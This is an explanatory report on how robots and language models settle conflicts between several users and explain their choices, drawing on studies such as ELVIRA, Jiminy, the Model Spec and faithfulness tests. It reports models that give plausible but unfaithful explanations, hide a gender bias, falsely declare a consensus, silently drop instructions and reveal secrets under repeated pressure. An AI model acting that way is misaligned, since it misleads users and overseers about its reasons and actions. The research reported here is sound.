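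Base scores could instead reflect expertise, so that a caregiver's arguments about health count for more. Civit and colleagues warn that this could systematically favour caregivers and reduce the care recipient's autonomy. Either way, base scores act as weights, like those in a weighted sum, so a robot that listed its arguments without their base scores would leave out part of the reason for its choice.

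### Settling a dilemma between stakeholders

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that advises an agent on moral questions without using numbers. The program represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, such as "devices that collect data should protect their users' privacy". The stakeholders can include the manufacturer and the legal system as well as the users. An argument combines facts with norms to reach a conclusion about what the agent should do.

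When the stakeholders' norms lead to incompatible obligations, Jiminy has three ways to settle the dilemma:

1. It puts everybody's arguments into one framework and checks which of them defeat others.
2. It pools the norms, so that an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
3. If the dilemma remains, it applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the situation.

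The main example is a smart speaker that overhears signs of a grave danger to society. The household's norms require it to protect privacy but also to report such dangers. The manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. Legal norms require it to comply with the law, and require companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR.

Combining the arguments leaves two defensible positions. The speaker can protect privacy, or it can collect the data and report the danger. Pooling the norms makes matters worse, because it leaves three defensible positions. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Together with the legal norm about such companies, this produces a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which conflicts with collecting data without permission.

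Jiminy's own rules then settle the question by giving the law priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data, and over the household when there is a grave danger. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the danger, but it does not protect the household's privacy. In a variant where the law permits devices not to protect privacy, pooling the norms settles the question without ranking the stakeholders.

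Jiminy explains the result by tracing which arguments defeated which. It rejects the argument for privacy because the legal argument defeats it, and the legal argument prevails because of the rule that puts the law above the household. The trace also records where each norm came from, so a family member can see that the speaker reported them under the household's own norm about reporting dangers, and that the law only settled the conflict between that norm and the household's norm about privacy.

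An earlier paper, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, works through a case in a family home. The house monitors air quality and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The arguments are:

- **The parents:** this is bad behaviour, so the house should tell them, and once they know it should not call the police.
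- **The manufacturer:** the house should be good to its customers and protect their privacy, so it should not call the police.
- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so the house should call the police.
- **The teenager:** if the smoking is for a medical purpose, it does not follow that it is illegal.

The house has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument. Two positions remain. The law's position promotes legality and health. The other combines the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments, which promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good treatment of customers and health.

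To choose between them, the house ranks these values, with legality first and health last. It then applies what the paper calls the democratic principle, under which one position is at least as good as another if, for every value the second promotes, the first promotes a value that ranks at least as high. Because legality ranks highest, the house calls the police.

The name is misleading because a single top-ranked value can outweigh any number of others. The paper also describes an elitist principle, under which one position ranks at least as high as another if every value it promotes ranks at least as high as some value the other promotes. Both positions promote health, the lowest value, so they tie under this principle.

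Part of the paper's explanation is that the house rejects the parents' argument because it accepts the law's argument, which attacks it. This is true but doesn't explain much, since the parents' argument also attacks the law's, and the house could have given the same explanation in reverse if it had chosen the other position. The ranking of values and the democratic principle determined which position the house chose. The full explanation mentions the principle, but the parents would need to hear the ranking too.

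Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply such rankings, though users might set their own for systems that cannot do much harm. If this family put autonomy first, the house would not call the police. Liao and colleagues do not say who should decide the ranking when stakeholders disagree, but they suggest that settling the disagreement may need another round of argument.

### Deciding who may see a photo

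*ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) combines arguments with numbers to help people who appear in the same photo agree on who may see it online. On most social networks, the person who uploads a photo decides who sees it, and the others can only object afterwards.

In ELVIRA, each person has a software agent that scores every possible audience for a photo in two ways. The first score, utility, is higher when the audience includes people the user wants to reach and lower when it leaves them out. Viewers the user did not choose raise or lower the score, depending on whether the user would rather share too widely or too narrowly. Closer friends count for more in this score.

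The second score measures how well an audience fits the user's values. Each user ranks openness to change, conservation, concern for others and self-interest. An audience gains 4 points for promoting the user's top value, 3 for the next, then 2 and 1, and loses as many for going against them. The agent multiplies the two scores, and the uploader's agent adds up the products for all users.

When an audience was bad for a user in both ways, the formula multiplied two negative numbers and wrongly gave a positive score. The researchers later corrected the formula so that such audiences receive a negative score.

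Next, the uploader's agent argues for an audience and tests the argument by asking whether another audience would have a higher total score, whether another with the same score would promote better values, and whether anybody would reject the offer. The agent assumes that people will accept any offer with the highest total score. It therefore always chooses an audience with that score and uses the values to break ties, so the argument is a way of presenting a sum.

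In the paper's example, Kay uploads a photo that also shows Dan and Zoe. Kay wants to share it with people up to three links away in the network, while Dan and Zoe want a limit of two. Zoe also wants to restrict it to closer friends than Kay and Dan do. ELVIRA chooses exactly what Zoe asked for and tells her, "you would get your way". It tells Kay that the decision is "the best compromise that solves the conflict", and that Kay's own choice would have made others unhappy and failed to protect everyone's privacy.

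Kay's explanation is contrastive and lists everyone's preferences, so Kay can work out that Zoe got her preference. But calling the result a compromise makes it sound as if each person gave something up. Kay also doesn't learn how the agents scored the options, or that the choice depended on a total.

Mosca and Such first tested ELVIRA in simulations on three portions of Facebook with 769 to 4,039 users, generating 500 conflicts between three people on each portion. They compared it with methods that maximized only utility, maximized only values, or let the uploader decide. Each of the first two did best on the measure it maximized but did not come close to the best result on the other. ELVIRA came close to the best result on both measures.

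They then asked 233 people to imagine themselves in six photos and each judge recommendations from one of the four methods. The program generated fictional preferences for the other people. Participants found ELVIRA's recommendations more acceptable than those based on utility alone or on the uploader's choice, but the differences were small, with effect sizes between 0.13 and 0.34. Overall, ELVIRA's recommendations were no more acceptable than those based on values alone.

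ELVIRA did much better when participants rated the information the program gave them. It was the only method with a positive average on every question, including whether they could understand how the tool worked. However, the other methods gave a result without reasons. The study is therefore good evidence that people prefer some explanation to none, but it does not show that arguments make better explanations than, say, a list of who gained and who lost. It also measured whether people felt they understood the tool, and Kay might feel that way without knowing that the agents added up scores.

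### Planning when moral theories disagree

The housemates might also disagree about what makes an action right. The 2025 paper *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the MDP to an agent that uses several moral theories. Each theory has its own criteria for judging outcomes. A utilitarian theory's criteria are benefits and harms, for example, while a duty-based theory's criterion is whether the agent has broken a duty.

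The agent compares plans using a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls *hypothetical retrospection*. For each possible outcome, it checks whether its decision would still be defensible looking back, given the information it had when it decided.

The paper's case study is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the person would survive without it. If the agent steals the insulin and the person would have survived anyway, the owner can complain of a needless theft. If it does nothing and the person dies, it has to defend letting someone die to avoid a theft. An agent that found the death harder to defend than the needless theft could give that as its reason for stealing. This reason combines a moral judgment with a prediction, and somebody could dispute either one. They could also ask how the agent weighed a broken duty against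 a death, since the two theories have no common unit.

### Justifying the combining rule

Ana may accept the robot's figures and still ask why it adds people's values together. The robot could answer that the household agreed to this rule or that the manufacturer chose it. That explains where the rule came from but does not justify it. A justification would start from principles Ana accepts and show that they lead to the result.

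In the theory of voting, such principles are called *axioms*. In 2020, Arthur Boixel and Ulle Endriss proposed a way for a computer to find justifications based on axioms, in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*. A justification in their sense consists of a set of axioms that the audience accepts and an explanation that applies those axioms to particular cases and shows that they force the outcome. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms, because contradictory axioms could justify anything.

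Suppose the housemates vote between 2 am and 7 am. Ana votes for 7 am, and Ben and Cal vote for 2 am. They accept three axioms:

- **Equal voters:** if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- **Equal options:** if everybody who voted for one option had voted for the other, the result would be reversed.
- **Responsiveness:** if two options tie and somebody who had abstained votes for one of them, that option wins.

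The justification begins with an imaginary vote in which Cal abstains:

1. Ana votes for 7 am and Ben for 2 am. If both switched to the other option, the result would have to be reversed.
2. But that switch produces the same votes as Ana and Ben swapping theirs, which must leave the result unchanged. Only a tie meets both requirements.
3. Cal now votes for 2 am, as in the real vote, so 2 am wins.

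The housemates reached the same result as majority rule without having to agree on that rule. For the cleaning robot, this would be only a justification, not a faithful explanation, because the robot did not count votes.

A similar argument does support adding values. It needs three different principles:

- It makes no difference which person gets which values.
- Adding the same amount to one person's values for both options does not change which option is better.
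- A change that benefits everybody is an improvement.

Switching from 7 am to 2 am costs one person 6 points and gives two people 4 points each. By the first principle, it doesn't matter who loses the 6 points. If three such changes are made one after another, with each housemate losing once, everyone loses 6 points once and gains 4 twice, ending up 2 points ahead. If 7 am were at least as good as 2 am, none of the three changes would be an improvement. By the second principle, the starting point doesn't matter, so all three together would not be an improvement either. But everyone has gained, which contradicts the third principle, so 2 am is better.

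The robot could tell Ana, "If the three of you took turns losing out, you would all be better off with this rule." This is probably the most persuasive defence of the sum it could give her. She could reply that the three of them don't take turns losing out, because she is the light sleeper every night.

She could also reject the second principle. Suppose the housemates replaced it with one that sounds just as reasonable: multiplying one person's values for both options by the same positive number does not change which option is better. Switching to 2 am leaves one person with a seventh of their value and gives the other two nine fifths of theirs. After three turns, with each person losing once, everyone has 1/7 × 9/5 × 9/5 of what they started with, or about 46%. Everyone is worse off, so 7 am is better.

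The first set of principles leads to the sum and the second to the product. They differ in whether people's zero points or their units should not matter, and few people have an opinion about that until they see which option it favours. A robot that picked its principles after making its choice could therefore find a respectable justification for either time. To prevent this, the household could agree on the principles before anyone knows whom they will help.

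### Long proofs and rejected axioms

Justifications can be much longer than these. With three voters who each rank three options, there are 216 possible sets of rankings, and with four options there are 13,824. A proof may go through many hypothetical sets of rankings before it reaches the one the voters actually gave.

Under the *Borda rule*, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Explainable Voting* (2020), by Dominik Peters and colleagues, proves that the number of steps needed to justify a Borda result grows at most with the square of the number of options, however many people vote. It also proves that this limit cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Justifications for three cleaning times can therefore stay short, but with thirty possible timetables, the longest might need roughly a hundred times as many steps.

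A person may not follow even a short proof. Liao and colleagues argue that a formal proof may satisfy a regulator but does not explain enough to ordinary people. Imaginary votes make the explanation harder to follow, since Ana might reasonably wonder why the robot is talking about a vote in which Cal abstained. The ELVIRA study gives only indirect evidence about this, because its participants did not have to follow a derivation. They were satisfied with a few sentences about consequences and values.

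An axiom can also be harder to judge than the outcome it supports. Ana knows whether she minds being woken at two in the morning, but she may have no view on adding constants to people's values. If she accepts the axiom because it sounds harmless and then dislikes the result, she has as much reason to doubt the axiom as to accept the result.

Even then, the proof is useful because it shows her that if she thinks 7 am was the better choice, she must reject at least one of the three principles behind the sum. She will probably object to the second, under which it doesn't matter how well off a person already is. The housemates can then discuss whether it should matter that 2 am leaves her with only 1 point.

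## How language models settle conflicts between users

The cleaning robot could answer Ana because it had a value for each person, a forecast for each cleaning time and a rule for combining them. Suppose the housemates instead share a group chat with a language model that sets the robot's timer. Ana writes that she needs to sleep, Ben says his guests arrive at eight, and Cal says power is cheapest at night. The model replies that the robot will clean at 2 am. It may have produced this reply without assigning anyone a value, and it may not have been given a combining rule.

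Training does not teach language models how to settle conflicts between users. Developers usually train them on conversations with a single user, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). None of the chat interfaces tested in the paper had separate roles for several users, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests into one user's message and label each with a name. Anyone who wants to explain such a model's choice has to infer from its behavior how it chooses between people.

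### The order that developers want

Developers do publish one kind of combining rule, which is an order of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions in five levels:

1. **Root:** fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds a service on the model.
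4. **User:** instructions from the people who use the service.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that a user can override without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. The August 18, 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to this order of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow the spirit of higher instructions as well as the letter.

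This strict priority makes some choices easy to explain. Suppose a landlord's app runs the group chat, and its developer has told the model never to schedule cleaning between midnight and 6 am. If Cal asks for 2 am, the model refuses simply because the developer's instruction outranks his. But Ana, Ben and Cal are all users, so the order does not rank them against each other. When two instructions at the same level conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow the later one. That makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but applied literally to a group chat, it gives the decision to whoever writes last.

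Companies may have to tell regulators how their models should rank different instructions. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to describing this ranking, which covers instructions such as a user's request and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a service gives the model. This description does not show that the model follows the ranking.

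### What decides whose instruction wins

An instruction from a service's operator usually comes earlier than a user's instruction, arrives in a special system message, and reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of these differences. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains instructions that can't all be followed, such as different ways of capitalizing the same field name. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how the instructions reached the model. They tested 14 models that anyone can download, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies.

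When two conflicting lines were in the same message, each model followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, each model followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time. These figures exclude replies that followed neither line. One line came from the user and the other from a note saved in an earlier session, so the study did not test two people who disagree. If models treat requests from two people as they treated these lines, whose request the model follows in the flat could depend on whether the app merges the housemates' messages before sending them. A truthful answer to Ana might then be "because Ben's request came first", which nobody in the flat would accept as a good reason.

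The study included two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When conflicting instructions came in separate messages, these models followed the later instruction only about 47% of the time, although OpenAI wants later instructions to prevail. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*.

The models often didn't follow the operator's policy either. When it came first in the system message, the two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76% of its conflicts with a later line, but the Qwen models did so in only 6% to 42%. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same words, with the same label, came first in a user's message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause is uncertain, because the system message also contained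 the tool descriptions, which may have drawn attention away from the policy.

Models do better when the prompt tells them whose requests count for more. Yang and colleagues gave 26 models conflicting requests from fictitious office workers, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. In one case, a chief executive wants to halt the development of a new product and an engineer wants to continue it. The model had to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. In two other tests, it guarded confidential information, such as a salary database, and arranged meetings for people with different calendars. These are the scores out of 100 for six of the models:

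| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorized people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
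| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the models carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. The conflict may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also gave four models only the requests of the people with the highest authority, one person at a time. Two models improved, by 6 and 11 percentage points, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. For those last two models, the requests in the conflict cases may have been harder to carry out.

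Job titles can also influence a model that has been explicitly told to ignore them. In another test of the same four models, the researchers gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and stated in the prompt that authority depends on who owns the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the other three models were unaffected. An explanation that cited only the stated authority levels would therefore be incomplete for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues think authority should come from an explicit rule, such as one based on ownership or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They do not recommend ranking people by seniority in practice.

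Keeping track of several people is difficult in itself. In the meeting test, the four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organizer spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and requirements. A household assistant could therefore decide against Ana because it lost track of what she wanted, even if it gave her wishes full weight.

### When there are many ranks

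Some groups have more than two or three levels of authority. A group chat might have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, but a model would normally treat them all as users. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 853 tasks with up to twelve ranks. Each ranked instruction had a number, and the prompt told the model to follow the instruction with the lowest number when instructions conflicted. In about half the tasks, the model wrote a short program after being given conflicting style rules, such as how far to indent lines. The other tasks came from the instructions of 46 real agents.

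The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. A model failed a task if it missed a single winning instruction, so Gemini could have resolved more than half of the conflicts correctly. The programming tasks had six winning instructions on average, and a model with an independent 86% chance of following each one would follow all six only about 40% of the time.

More ranks and conflicts made the tasks harder. Depending on the model, accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower on programming tasks with twelve ranks and up to eleven conflicts than on those with six ranks and no conflicts, although the number of winning instructions was the same. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high effort.

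Results also depended on how the prompt expressed the ranks. When the researchers changed the tags so that the highest number won, GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's pass rates on the programming tasks each fell by about 8 percentage points. In another test, the researchers changed the numbers by at most three without changing their order. This changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, in 4% to 17% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

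Even if the housemates agreed on a ranking and wrote it into the chat, the model might not apply it. So before telling Ana that she lost because Ben ranks higher, somebody should check that swapping their ranks would change the result.

### Whether users hear about the conflict

Models seldom mention that they have dropped an instruction, so a person who reads only the reply is unlikely to find out. In Laddha and colleagues' tests with two conflicting instructions, no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed some warnings. Many of the tasks also called for an action or a strictly formatted answer, which leaves little room for comment.

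A model can also report agreement where there is none. In one of Yang and colleagues' meeting tests, Llama 3 70B declared a consensus although a participant had explicitly said the time did not suit them. For Ana, this would be worse than no message, because the model would be telling the other housemates that she had agreed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a model to leave some of its choices unexplained. It says that a model should typically ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one or that a later one replaces. If a model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it has no way to proceed. The *Model Spec* also mentions caveats for privileged information and notes that users may not know that a developer's instructions exist.

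It is unclear whether "cannot" covers a request that the model is able to carry out but that another instruction overrides. If it covers only requests beyond the model's abilities, the model need not tell Ana that Ben's later message replaced hers. If it also covers overridden requests, the model should tell her that it will not clean at 7 am, but it still need not give a contrastive explanation of why it followed Ben's message instead of hers.

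OpenAI also commits to being transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behavior, but mainly by publishing the *Model Spec*. Ana could look up the rule that later messages prevail, but that would not tell her whether the rule, the position of her message or something else had decided her case. OpenAI says the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

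A model that explains conflicts freely may reveal too much. In the confidentiality test, some simulated users tried to get information they were not entitled to, for example by falsely claiming authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything it shouldn't, but it often failed to help users who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, so a model that protects a secret at first may reveal it after repeated requests.

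### Who chooses the combining rule

The housemates' choice between 2 am and 7 am depends on the rule for combining their preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) examines how language models handle such cases. The model received two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one option. Half of the sets of ratings were artificial, and half came from real film ratings. In 1,200 of the 2,000 sets, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating.

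In one of these cases, the two people's ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the largest sum of ratings, and option D is best for the less satisfied person. When the prompt let the model choose how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

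Du gave each of the three models every set of ratings under three conditions, producing 18,000 replies. When the prompt did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of the cases where the two rules favoured different options. When the user kept that decision and told the model to ask, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 such cases. They almost always showed which option each approach favoured and asked the user to choose. When the user left the decision to the model, it always recommended one option.

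The models could apply both rules perfectly when told which to use, but they differed in what they chose for themselves. This table shows how often their recommendations matched the largest sum in the cases where the rules disagreed:

| Model | Artificial ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Artificial ratings, model free to choose | Film ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Film ratings, model free to choose |
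|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the option with the highest minimum rating. But Du notes that a match does not prove that a model used this rule. The prompt that let the model choose also asked for a short explanation, which may account for some of the difference between the conditions.

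A household could replace its assistant with an equally capable one and find that Ana now gets her way more often, even though no one changed the rule. Recommendations can also change when the model stays the same. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the recommended option changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5.

This complicates the test of leaving out one person's wishes. If a developer resends the housemates' chat without Ben's message and the model now picks 7 am, the change might be due to chance. The developer would need to send both versions many times and compare how often the model picks each hour. The developer could then explain the choice in terms of frequencies, for example that the model chose 2 am in 90% of runs with Ben's message and 30% without it.

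The simplest remedy is to have the model ask before it acts. If the housemates told it not to decide how to trade off their wishes, it would probably say that 2 am gives the highest total and 7 am protects the person who would do worst, then ask which they prefer. Ana would hear about the conflict while she could still influence the result. Asking every time would be tiresome, and models may ask when they don't need to. In Du's tests, when both people had the same favourite and the user had kept the decision for themselves, Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended that favourite in only 83% of cases. The housemates could instead choose a rule once and tell the model to keep applying it.

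### Weights that shift between calls

A language model can also act as a judge that scores options for a group. Developers use such scores to train other models. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the scores depend partly on how a plan presents the people involved. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people and produced 55 versions of each, changing the order, wording or layout but not the content. Three language models then scored every version.

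In one case, changing only the order in which the plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance in scores between versions of the same plan was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, this variance was about 2.6 times what the researchers got by scoring an identical text repeatedly.

Part of the problem is that the judge has to estimate how satisfied each person would be and, at the same time, decide how much each person counts. The score is in effect a weighted sum of the satisfaction estimates.

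When the researchers asked a judge to state each person's weight and satisfaction, the weights changed from one version of a plan to the next. Because the weights always add up to 1, changing them has no effect if everybody is equally satisfied. It matters most when some people are much more satisfied than others, which is also when somebody is likely to ask for an explanation.

In the flat, 7 am wins if Ana's weight rises by more than 20%, with the increase taken equally from Ben's and Cal's weights. Weights typically varied by about 7% in the tests with three travellers, so a shift this large would be unusual, but smaller shifts could easily change the outcome of closer decisions.

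Zheng and colleagues' remedy, which they call DecompR, separates the two tasks. It fixes everyone's weight before the judge sees any plan, using these steps:

1. A program lists each person's firm requirements, softer wishes and conflicts with other people.
2. It adds them up to give a difficulty score dᵢ, in which softer wishes and conflicts count for less than firm requirements.
3. It turns the difficulty scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ/τ). A larger τ makes the weights more equal.

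The judge then estimates each person's satisfaction separately, seeing only that person's wishes and the plan. Other programs check facts and firm requirements where possible, so less depends on the judge's opinion. In the researchers' example, with τ = 2, three travellers get these weights:

| Traveller | Firm requirements | Softer wishes | Difficulty | Weight | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
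| A | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The plan scores 0.55 with these weights, compared with 0.72 if the weights were equal, because it serves A badly. The method gives more weight to people who are hard to satisfy, on the reasoning that they have the most to lose from a shared plan compared with travelling alone. But this also rewards people for making demands. If the housemates used this method, Ana could increase her weight by presenting her wishes as firm requirements.

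Fixing the weights made scores modestly more stable for large groups. With eight travellers, the variance between versions was 0.96 when the judge chose the weights and 0.75 with DecompR's weights at τ = 5. With five travellers, it was 0.88 either way. Equal weights did about as well as DecompR's, with a variance of 0.72 for eight travellers. Shifting weights accounted for only 2% to 7% of the total variance in scores.

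The researchers also trained versions of a model to plan group trips, using different scoring methods. On 650 test tasks, the version trained with DecompR scored 7.07 for group satisfaction and 49.8 for fairness, while the version trained with a judge's overall scores scored 6.50 and 46.4. Since DecompR also checks facts and estimates each person's satisfaction separately, the comparison does not show how much the fixed weights contributed.

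Fixed weights make a choice easier to explain, a benefit these scores do not measure. A judge that sets its own weights may use different weights for 2 am and 7 am. Part of the gap between the two options' scores would then come from the change in weights, and a list of people's gains and losses could not account for that part. If the weights are the same for both options, people's gains and losses explain the whole gap, as they did for the robot.

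An assistant that estimated the housemates' satisfaction separately, and chose by the weighted total, could tell Ana:

"Before I compared any times, I gave you, Ben and Cal a weight of one third each. I estimated your satisfaction at 1 out of 10 for 2 am and 7 for 7 am. I estimated Ben's and Cal's at 9 each for 2 am and 5 each for 7 am, so 2 am had the higher total."

Ana can check the weights against what the household agreed and correct the estimate of her own satisfaction. The estimates come from a language model and may depend on the order of the housemates' messages, so the assistant should also repeat them with the messages in a different order and tell her if the result is sometimes 7 am.

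## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

An assistant could give Ana that answer without having done the calculation. A language model can write about equal weights and a higher total even if it used no weights, so Ana couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it had.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning. Suppose the model picked 2 am because Ben's message came first. If it said it chose that time because Ben's guests arrive at eight, the explanation would sound sensible but be false. The faithful explanation, that Ben wrote first, would sound absurd.

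A fluent answer to "Why 2 am rather than 7 am?" is weak evidence of what caused the choice, because anyone who had read the housemates' messages and knew the result could write one. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that training makes models coherent and helpful, and that models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. These traits make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

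### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

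The same test works on a group chat:

1. Run the agent many times on the original messages, each time in a fresh conversation, and record its choices and explanations.
2. Remove or alter one person's message and run the agent as many times again.
3. Measure how much the share of runs that pick each option changes.
4. Count how many of the original explanations credit that person's message.
5. Repeat this for each person and compare the effects with the explanations.

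The following counts for the flat are invented.

| Message removed | Runs out of 100 that pick 2 am | Change | Original explanations that credit the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – | – |
| Ben's | 31 | −49 | 60 |
| Cal's | 78 | −2 | 90 |
| Ana's | 96 | +16 | 45 |

The assistant credits Cal most often in its explanations, but removing Cal's message hardly changes anything. If the assistant tells Ana that it chose 2 am because Cal wanted cheap power, she should doubt that explanation.

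Matton and colleagues summarize such comparisons by correlating the effect of each fact with how often the explanations cite it. A score of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly. In the flat example, correlating the sizes of the changes with the last column gives about −0.47. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, each plus or minus about 0.3. On one question, about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, although removing that detail affected its answers more than removing any other. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

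A less demanding standard requires only that an explanation rank the causes correctly. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call this *order-faithfulness* in *LIBERTy*. The order in the flat is Ben, Ana, Cal by size of effect, but Cal, Ben, Ana by number of mentions. Only one of the three pairs, Ben before Ana, is in the right order.

No published study appears to have removed one user's message from a group conversation and compared the effect with the model's stated reasons. The closest is probably *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), which gave four small language models invented ratings from groups of four people and had each model recommend ten items and explain how it chose them. With 25 items to choose from, Gemma 3's lists were closest to those of a rule that picks the items with the highest rating from any one person. Yet 74%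 of its explanations described averaging the ratings. This only suggests that those explanations were wrong, because Gemma 3's lists were almost as close to those that averaging would give.

Some of the other claims are harder to defend. With 75 items, 64% of the explanations from another model, Mistral NeMo, cited diversity as a criterion, although the items were only numbered labels with ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues did not remove anybody's ratings, so their study cannot show whose ratings decided a recommendation. *TriEx* (2026) also reports systematic failures of faithfulness in language models' explanations of their moves in a multiplayer game, but the models do not serve the other players.

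### What can go wrong with the test

With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error for Cal's effect is about 11 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Cal's message might have raised the share for 2 am by up to 13 points or lowered it by up to 9. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,400 runs of each version. Ben's effect is clear even with 100 runs of each, since it lies between about 37 and 61 points.

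Matton and colleagues collected only 50 answers per question, which would widen the margin for Cal to 16 points. They compensated by pooling results from similar questions, assuming that related facts have effects of similar size. A household could likewise combine results from many evenings.

A message can also seem irrelevant because the model has the same information from another source. If Dee had also written that power is cheap at night, removing only Cal's message would leave the argument in the chat, so one would have to remove both, as with the two arsonists. Even without Dee's message, the model may have learned in training that power often costs less at night. Changing Cal's message is then more informative than deleting it. If the share for 2 am fell from 80% to 50% when Cal instead wrote that power was cheapest at 7 am, the price did matter, but the model would have assumed the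 usual price without Cal's message.

Edits can change more than intended. Deleting Cal's message makes the chat shorter and may change whose message comes first, which can itself affect the choice. It can also leave Ben's "Cal has a point" referring to nothing. A better edit replaces Cal's message with one of similar length saying that any time would suit him. A useful control is to reword the original message without changing its meaning. If rewording alone moves the share by 10 points, a 10-point change after removing the message is little evidence that what Cal said affected the choice.

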